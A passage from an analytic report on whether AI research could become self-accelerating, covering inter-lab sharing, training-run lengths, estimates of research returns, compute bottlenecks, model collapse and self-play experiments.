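Laboratories also improve one another's research through publications, shared software and people who change employers. Suppose an improvement of size 1 in one laboratory leads, a generation later, to improvements of 0.7 in the same laboratory and 0.4 in a second, identical one. Without sharing, the effects would shrink from 1 to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 over the next three generations. With sharing in both directions, the total across both laboratories would grow from 1 to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, so the improvements are self-amplifying only when the laboratories share them.

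Burtsev handles any number of laboratories by putting these figures into a matrix. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue, here 1.1, is the reproduction number of the whole network. A company whose own loop is below one therefore cannot conclude that the whole field is below one. But a network barely above one amplifies slowly. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a half-year delay, a lead grows by at most 21% a year. Sharing between competitors may also take longer than sharing within a company, which would slow the joint loop further.

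In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that share heavily get from the first capability marker to the second in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, despite having more research effort and a shorter delay. Burtsev chose the strength of the links between laboratories for illustration, so the comparison shows only that sharing can outweigh more effort and a shorter delay.

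### How long real generations take

Generation times in AI research range from seconds to decades, according to Ord. The quickest loops improve the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Post-training, which is further training after a model's main training run, also lets a company improve an existing model without starting again. Chan and colleagues report that a full training run can take three months or more. Better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

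| What AI improves | Time until the gain returns | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold around a fixed model | Seconds or more | The model runs again |
| An existing model, by post-training | No wait for a full training run | Further training and tests |
| The main training recipe | Three months or more | A full training run |
| The number of chips in use | Four months to five years | Construction of a data centre |
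| The design of chips | Typically years | Manufacturing |
| The method of making chips | Up to decades | New machines and factories |
| Knowledge of the physical world | As long as the process under study | Experiments outside computers |

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI's Colossus computing cluster took only 122 days to build, but that one to two years is more typical for data centres. It gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster.

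Experiments outside computers are harder to summarise because their length depends on the question. A trial of whether a treatment still works after a year takes at least a year, even if AI designs it in a minute. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback of this kind, whereas AI research needs much less of it.

The shortest loops change the least. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold might gain 50% on the first round, 25% on the second and 12.5% on the third. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds 2.4-fold. Ord expects the gains from loops like this to run out quickly unless the model also changes. Generation times of a few seconds then don't help, because the second condition of the theorem fails. A company can run many short loops between training runs, but it eventually needs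 the new model.

Epoch AI estimates that full training runs for frontier language models have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. Companies would have to reverse this trend to accelerate progress through shorter generations. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers.

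### Whether retraining blocks acceleration

If every new generation of AI has to train from scratch for three months, each cycle takes at least three months, even when the research takes only a week. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to people who argue that this delay would prevent an intelligence explosion driven by software. It argues that a company can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. When a better training method halves the compute needed for a given model, the company can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time.

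Forethought estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training time also has to halve, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore needs about 20% more progress than it would without retraining. Retraining slows the most dramatic explosions the most. In an extreme case, where one doubling of software is enough to double the pace of research, the requirement rises from one doubling to two.

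Companies would have a reason to shorten their runs even if they weren't trying to start an explosion. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a run that is too long achieves less than one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. Starting it T years earlier gives it more time but commits it to technology that is T years older. If technology improves at a rate g, the result is proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is largest when T is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 and the longest sensible run 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times faster, the longest sensible run would be about one month.

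The outcome is less favourable if AI automates research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. Forethought simulated this with software that initially doubles in little more than a month. In a typical case, the model reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining, after 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and after 16 months if it takes 100 days. These figures may still be optimistic, because the simulated company uses half its compute to train the same AI continuously and never has to start over, as it might with a new network design. A minimum generation time would also prevent growth from reaching infinity, so the figures are more useful for comparing early growth.

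The reply assumes that a company can divide training among its chips well enough to finish sooner. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why this assumption may be wrong. Many computations in a training run or an experiment must wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can do more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. A million AI researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results.

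Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. New technology can raise this ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as research effort, the standard models hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology the research is improving, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies to AI research, since economists have barely studied the question. Chan and colleagues likewise find no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI progress.

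In the example from Chan and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months of full automation. If the AI researchers instead improve only when a new model arrives, at a fixed interval of three months, the same returns to research take a little over three years to produce that speedup, and A has to rise about 300,000-fold first instead of 370-fold. With a new model every month, it takes about two years. Retraining slows the acceleration in both cases but doesn't stop it, and the three-month interval also requires far more room for improvement in the software.

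## Estimates from the historical record of AI progress

A closed loop in which AI does all the research accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above one. No frontier company runs such a loop, so researchers have to estimate r from the record of the open loop. Since about 2012, companies and universities have rapidly increased their effort on AI software, and the compute needed for a given result has fallen rapidly. Central estimates of r range from just under one to about two. These estimates are weaker evidence about a closed loop than they seem, because the supply of chips grew throughout the period.

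### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, A grows steadily only if growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A, so r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of R

For a rough calculation, take the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, about 3.3-fold a year for AI chips and, say, 2.5-fold for staff. Researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. With growth rates as natural logarithms, and compute making up the other two thirds, the sum is:

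growth of effort = 2/3 × 1.19 + 1/3 × 0.92 ≈ 1.10

So effort triples every year. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of training language models also triples every year, again a growth rate of 1.10. This makes r equal to 1.10/1.10, or 1, which is exactly on the threshold.

The division works only if growth has been steady for long enough and the analyst has counted the right inputs. Suppose ten people work on a new program for five years. The program gets faster every year as they find the obvious improvements, but their effort doesn't grow, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true value of r.

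Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. They measured efficiency by converting the playing strength of successive versions into savings in computing power, and effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4. They then fitted the whole equation to 255 data points, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut had overstated r almost threefold and put it above the threshold of one, although the better estimate is too close to one to rule out an r above it.

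### Software compared with the whole economy

Most fields have no records as good as Stockfish's. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. They started with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 37 and calculated how much each field's average rate narrowed that range.

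| Field | Years | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

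Fast progress doesn't imply a high r. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but the number of people working on them grew by only about 9% a year, while the number in computer vision nearly doubled every year. The ranges also assume that Jones's equation is correct, and a single trend isn't enough to test that.

Estimates for the wider economy are much lower. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020) found that progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research effort. For US productivity as a whole, their central estimate implies an r of about 0.32. At that value, research effort would have to grow almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity.

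When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US data, they got a similar value, 0.25, but could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap between 0.3 for the economy and 1.4 for computer vision is real. Part of it may arise because research effort was measured by wage-adjusted spending for the economy and by the number of paper authors for computer vision.

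### Two ways to count the effort behind language models

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% range entirely above one.

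Ho and Whitfill then measured research inputs by OpenAI's compute spending and staff instead of by papers. From late 2022 to 2025, the spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and the staff about 2.3-fold. They estimate that compute takes about two thirds of the research budget, and they again assume that efficiency triples every year. These figures give an r of about 0.96. The field and the method of measuring progress are the same as before, so the change in how inputs are measured is enough to move r across the threshold.

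Both counts leave out some of the research effort. Language models use a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision research, so counting only papers on language omits some relevant work. Counting only OpenAI's inputs omits all the academic work that its researchers build on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But academic ideas may be much less useful at the scale of frontier models, in which case leaving them out has little effect on the estimate.

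A larger correction applies when the company stops buying chips. Suppose compute and labour multiply together in research, with a weight of two thirds on compute. AI can still supply more labour, but each 1% increase raises research effort by only a third of a per cent, so a closed loop accelerates only if r is above three. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r, 1.9, falls to about 0.6 after this correction, and all the others are lower.

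### How fast efficiency has been growing

Efficiency growth is at least as uncertain as effort growth. The 2024 estimate of a threefold yearly gain has a 95% range of 1.5 to 64, and it covers only the main training run. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. This scale is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The paper's main method yields a sixfold gain a year, and two alternatives yield 10-fold and 20-fold. Aaron Scher's median estimate, also from 2025, is 16-fold.

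Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. According to the review, data is scarce because companies rarely disclose training compute and tests become too easy within a few years. One common method is to pick a level of ability and find later models that reached it with less compute. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a full year, the gain would be 240-million-fold.

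The table shows the value of r that each rate implies if research effort triples every year. The last column divides r by three, for a loop with fixed compute in which compute and labour multiply together.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | r after the correction for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
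| Main method of Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Scher's median | 16-fold | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 50-fold | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Raising the estimate of progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year roughly doubles r, which makes an explosion look considerably more likely if compute is not a bottleneck. If it is, efficiency would have to grow more than 27-fold a year to pass the test. The 10-fold figure may also overstate r, because part of it could reflect a recent acceleration. If so, the formula for r no longer applies, because it assumes steady growth. Epoch AI cites one estimate that training models to reason before they answer brought roughly a 10-fold gain on some tests.

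### Whether more labour can make up for less compute

The correction for fixed compute assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is one. If σ is higher, an r above one is again enough for an explosion, because AI researchers can make up for the lack of additional compute, for instance by designing better experiments. If σ is lower, the loop could explode only if ideas got easier to find as A rose. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* considers that condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant human staff could also produce an explosion.

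In that paper, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. σ is 2 if a 1% fall in the relative price leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee, and zero if the company keeps the same ratio whatever the price.

The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company probably had. They found no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute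 for every company and year, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024.

In their first model, research needs compute and labour, and any computation is as good as any other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. The estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

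The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. If those runs become ten times larger while computation becomes half as expensive, each such experiment costs five times as much. In the data, the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if the experiments were essential. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

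So the same purchases imply that a closed loop has either a good chance of accelerating or almost none, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu found the same contradiction in several variations of the data. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, which is evidence against the first model, because σ should not have changed if that model were correct.

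The second model assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run therefore never changes, so one of the model's two inputs is constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which probably explains some of the very close fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

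Nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio has stayed constant. The estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs implies a ratio of experimental to training compute of nine to one, not one to three. That estimate counts all training that did not directly produce a released model as experimental, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar splits for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of models. A different ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if it had stayed constant, because it would multiply every observation by the same factor. The estimates depend on how the ratio changed over time, which a figure for one year does not show.

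Both models also leave out a way round the bottleneck. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, compute and labour rise together, and σ matters much less. In the second model, Whitfill and Wu assume that this gain cancels out because the company also uses it to train a better frontier model, and experiments have to scale with that model. A company with a fixed stock of chips could choose to experiment on models no better than today's, but the results might not carry over to better ones.

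Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive, and later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of the closed loop, covers only how well AI labour replaces human labour and leaves compute bottlenecks to future research.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Compute for training runs matters to r, as does compute for experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many of the gains usually credited to better algorithms depend on the size of the training run.

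Researchers trained small language models and replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, to measure how much more compute the models needed to predict text equally well. Most single improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so multiplying their separate gains overstates the total. For improvements since the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, multiplying gives a 22-fold gain, but the measured gain was about 8-fold.

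The comparison between the two designs came out differently at different scales. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested showed almost no such pattern. They extended the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 and divided the total gain since 2012 into three factors:

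- The transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain.
- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data accounts for a 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale.
- Everything else they included accounts for a 2.6-fold gain.

Together these make a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In a very small training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the same eleven years of research would have brought only about a 20-fold gain, or 1.3-fold a year.

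An estimate of r based on the 3,360-fold gain credits researchers with progress that also required more chips. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold gain is 37% as large. If research effort had grown just as fast but training compute had stayed at the small scale, the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use would have been about 0.5.

Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency can grow without any new ideas. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, needs about half as much compute as a standard transformer, and they assume that this holds at every scale. If a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more chips, its efficiency measured against an LSTM rises by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but its efficiency measured against a standard transformer doesn't rise at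 all. Because this kind of progress depends on adding chips, it would stop immediately in a closed loop.

An AI company that could get no new chips would still be better off today than in 2012. If its AI researchers discovered a successor to the transformer with a similar advantage at large scale, the company would already have the chips to benefit from it. But they might struggle to recognise it, because such a design may look unremarkable or even worse than the existing one in small experiments, and the company could run few large ones.

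The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest models in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the results for 2023 extrapolate the trend to runs about 100,000 times larger than the largest LSTM runs. Epoch AI, which reviewed the paper before its latest revision, quoted a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, but for runs about eight times larger still. The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023 and do not test better training data, which may account for much of the progress since. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. It still concludes that dependence on scale makes a software explosion less likely, though not impossible.

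### Inputs that grew together

A longer record of the same kind would not solve these problems, because staff, compute and data have all grown together. Suppose staff grow 2.5-fold a year, compute 3.3-fold and efficiency 3-fold, and β is 1. If all the progress came from people, a 1% rise in labour would speed up research by 1.2%, and a closed loop would accelerate. If half came from people and half from compute, the same rise would speed up research by only 0.6%, and the loop would slow down. If all of it came from compute, adding AI researchers would not speed up research at all. All three explanations fit the record equally well, and so would a fourth in which most of the progress came from better data.

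When research effort and productivity rise together, the data contain little information for estimating λ and β separately. In the US data, the correlation between the two series is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of figures are worth about as much for this purpose as three independent observations. Dividing the growth rates gives the right r when growth is steady, but steady growth also makes it impossible to identify the two exponents from the data. Knowing r alone is not enough, because the strength of an acceleration also depends on λ−β.

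More research effort can speed up progress, but fast progress can also lead to more effort, because companies hire people and buy chips when research is going well. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes effort but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish and did not find a suitable one.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and their yearly spending on experiments and on AI that does research. These figures would improve the estimates of r and might settle how the ratio of experiments to training runs has changed. They would not show what happens when labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, since no company has tried that.

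Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software, or checking whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Random budgets would separate the effect of compute from those of skill and timing, which isn't possible with the historical record. But testing whether the results hold at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

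## Experiments in which models train on their own output

Researchers can easily cut off the supply of new data to study a closed feedback loop, whereas no AI company will stop buying chips for three years to test whether its loop can accelerate. They train a model, generate text with it, train a second model on that text, and repeat without adding anything from outside. This takes only small models and a few chips. In the simplest version, the models get worse with each generation, but they can improve if something other than the model determines which outputs go into the next training set.

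### Why rare cases disappear

Suppose a collection of 100 sentences includes one about aardvarks. A model that learns the collection perfectly will mention aardvarks in 1% of its sentences. If it writes 100 sentences for the next model to learn from, the chance that none of them is about aardvarks is 0.99^100, or 37%. If that happens, the next model learns nothing about aardvarks, and no later generation can recover them.

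When a model generates M samples, a case that makes up a share q of the data has a (1−q)^M chance of disappearing, so generating more samples lowers the risk for any case with a fixed share. In a set of 10,000 sentences, a topic with a 1% share almost never disappears. But a case that occurs only once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, even if both contain a trillion sentences. About 73% of these single cases are gone after five generations, and about 84% after ten.

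In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe how models degrade when each generation trains on the previous generation's output, which they call model collapse. At first the models lose rare cases, and later their output becomes narrow and barely resembles the original data. Sampling is the main cause, but networks that are too small or imperfectly trained add errors, which the next generation learns as fact.

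Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a dataset as large as the original, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they gave every generation a random 10% of the original text and trained for twice as long, performance fell only slightly.

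The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a fifth-generation model continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model was tiny by the standards of 2026, and the researchers trained on its output without removing the bad samples. They generated the text by searching for the most probable continuation, which by itself tends to leave out rare cases.

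### Replacing real data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that old text stays on the internet when new models appear. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, starting with a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers either replaced the previous training data with it or added it to all the data so far. Error rose from generation to generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they let it accumulate.

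Accumulation also gives later models more data, so another version of the experiment used equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic. Performance still declined, though more slowly. Both the original stories and the amount of text therefore affected performance.

A simple statistical model helps explain the difference. Suppose each generation fits a straight line to noisy data and then generates new data from the fit. With full replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. With accumulation, the tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the fit a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The table gives approximate errors relative to the first model's.

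| What each generation trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only new synthetic data, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| Only new synthetic data, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All real and synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however long the loop runs.

The language experiment was an easy test, however, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories at a kindergarten reading level, so there were few rare cases to lose. In an experiment with photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

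*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a synthetic share as low as 0.1% as enough to halt progress. Much of the apparent conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term when error keeps growing with each generation, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for a lasting gap between a model trained on a mixture and one trained on real data alone. Both findings can hold if synthetic data makes every model somewhat worse but the error doesn't keep growing.

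Later work has specified more precisely when models collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that an earlier proof showed that a steady share of real data is sufficient for stability, but people misread it as showing that this share is necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

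An average can hide the loss of rare cases. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites the concern that model collapse may affect languages with little written text earlier and more severely than others. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast how likely a model is to lose most of its coverage of a particular rare group.

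Recursive self-improvement requires more than preventing collapse. A model's unfiltered samples contain no facts about the world that the model lacked, so a loop that trains on them can at best preserve what the original data taught it. Accumulating data sometimes reduced the error in the story experiment, but the later models also trained for more steps.

### What an outside check adds

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 10% of its attempts. If it trains on all of its answers, the expected success rate stays at 10%. If a program first removes the wrong answers, the model trains only on correct ones and should succeed more often. At a 10% success rate, the model has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from in 16 attempts. By identifying which answers are right, the program adds information that the model lacked. A proof checker provides the same kind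 of information for proofs, and the rules of Go provide it for games.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries many problems whose answers can be checked, and training makes the kinds of answers that pass the check more likely. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on this kind of feedback.

The method only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because it learns from its own correct answers. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. In the usual version, people also have to supply the problems and their answers or tests.

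### Self-play that starts from a pretrained model

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own problems. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The same model must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python also checks the model's answers.

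Training also rewards the model for proposing useful problems. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and otherwise it is one minus the success rate. For example, the reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts. As the model improves, it has to propose harder problems to get the same reward.

The table gives the average scores on tests of programming and mathematics that people had written.

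| Pretrained model | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programs.

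Zhao and colleagues' phrase "zero data" applies only to the final stage of training. All the models had already trained on large amounts of text, and this earlier training made a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 3.2 points, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 10.2. People also designed the three types of problem and the rewards. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

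This loop counts as closed even though it depends on Python, because Python stays the same throughout and the new facts come from running programs on existing chips. The experiment therefore shows that a closed loop can improve a model well beyond its starting point. It doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration, because the improved model never designed a better training method. On problems like those in its training, the 3-billion-parameter model also appeared to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the larger models kept improving.

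*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes several ways in which later systems stall. Models that propose their own problems often settle on a narrow range of problems that earn the reward, so the solver runs out of new material. In one study of programming, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. The tests in that study were genuine, so a reliable check doesn't always prevent this collapse.

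Researchers also disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the gains end once the model reliably solves every problem it could previously solve occasionally. Further progress would then require better pretraining, a different design or some other source of new ability.

### Evaluation in the wider literature

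Chen and colleagues classify the papers by what a system improves and by how much people take part. A system can improve its behaviour while in use (393 papers), its own training (340), the evaluation of its outputs (318) or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers are about theory, limits and safety. People may review every change, audit the results of an automatic check, or do neither. Chen and colleagues call the last case "closed", whether or not the supply of chips grows.

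They also distinguish bounded refinement from open-ended improvement. In bounded refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests. In open-ended improvement, it also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers are about bounded refinement, usually with people auditing the results. This literature therefore provides evidence that AI can improve at tasks people have defined, but little about systems that also decide what counts as better.

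The survey's main finding is that improvement tends to be stronger when the method of evaluation is more reliable.

| How the system judges its output | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Formal proof checkers | Few tasks can be stated formally |
| Running code against tests | Wrong code can pass incomplete tests |
| Other AI models as judges | The judge has limits and biases of its own |
| The model's own confidence | It may be most confident about its mistakes |

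In one study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly rephrased what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. Another study found that instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by AI brought no measurable gain.

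One exception is a method that improves a model's programming by training it on its own samples. The method changes how the model generates the samples but doesn't check whether they are correct. Nobody knows how far such gains can go. Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as qualitative rather than a measured law. They collected only a sample of papers, 74% of which date from 2026, and it excludes AI companies' unpublished work.

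Many researchers now try to improve the evaluator together with the model, for example by training a model to verify answers or by using tests and programs to improve each other. This could extend self-improvement to tasks whose answers are hard to check, but the evaluator may also learn the model's mistakes.

Choosing research projects is one such task. A test of twelve leading models on 1,099 research proposals found that they were too optimistic to judge reliably whether a proposal was sound. Chen and colleagues add that even a perfect judge of proposals wouldn't necessarily know which questions to ask.

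Some researchers conclude that models trained in a loop with no outside signal get worse, but that nobody knows how much outside signal is needed to prevent this. They cite a theoretical argument that models decline if the outside share of the signal shrinks to zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that this decline isn't inevitable when new data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. The minimum share therefore depends on the kind of model and on how it uses its old data, and there may be no general figure.

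### Better algorithms or better data

Better data also make historical estimates of algorithmic efficiency harder to interpret. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and attributed the roughly threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that such estimates count all progress that didn't come from compute as algorithmic, and that much of the recent progress came from better data.

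Millidge's main example is Qwen3 (2025), which performs far better than Llama 2 (2023) despite a nearly identical design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Examples that companies buy from experts also count as better data. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence ("just vibes") and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

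*pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind that combined seven model designs with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 arithmetic operations of training, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newest design improved it 3.7-fold.

The gains from newer data and newer design overlap. Together they came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Data contribute more whichever is added first. The newest data bring a 12-fold gain if added first and about a 4-fold gain if added after the newest design. The newest design brings a 3.7-fold gain if added first and a 1.25-fold gain if added after the newest data.

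This supports Millidge for the period since 2019, but it doesn't show that algorithms were unimportant before then, because the oldest design in the experiment, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the change from the LSTM to the transformer. Their estimate is for training runs about 1,300 times larger than the largest in the data experiment. Better data may matter less at that scale, because large models have more capacity for mediocre text. Many design improvements also made large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

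The tests also differ. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while the data experiment used mostly multiple-choice questions. Training on exam-style material probably helps much more with answering those questions than with predicting ordinary text.

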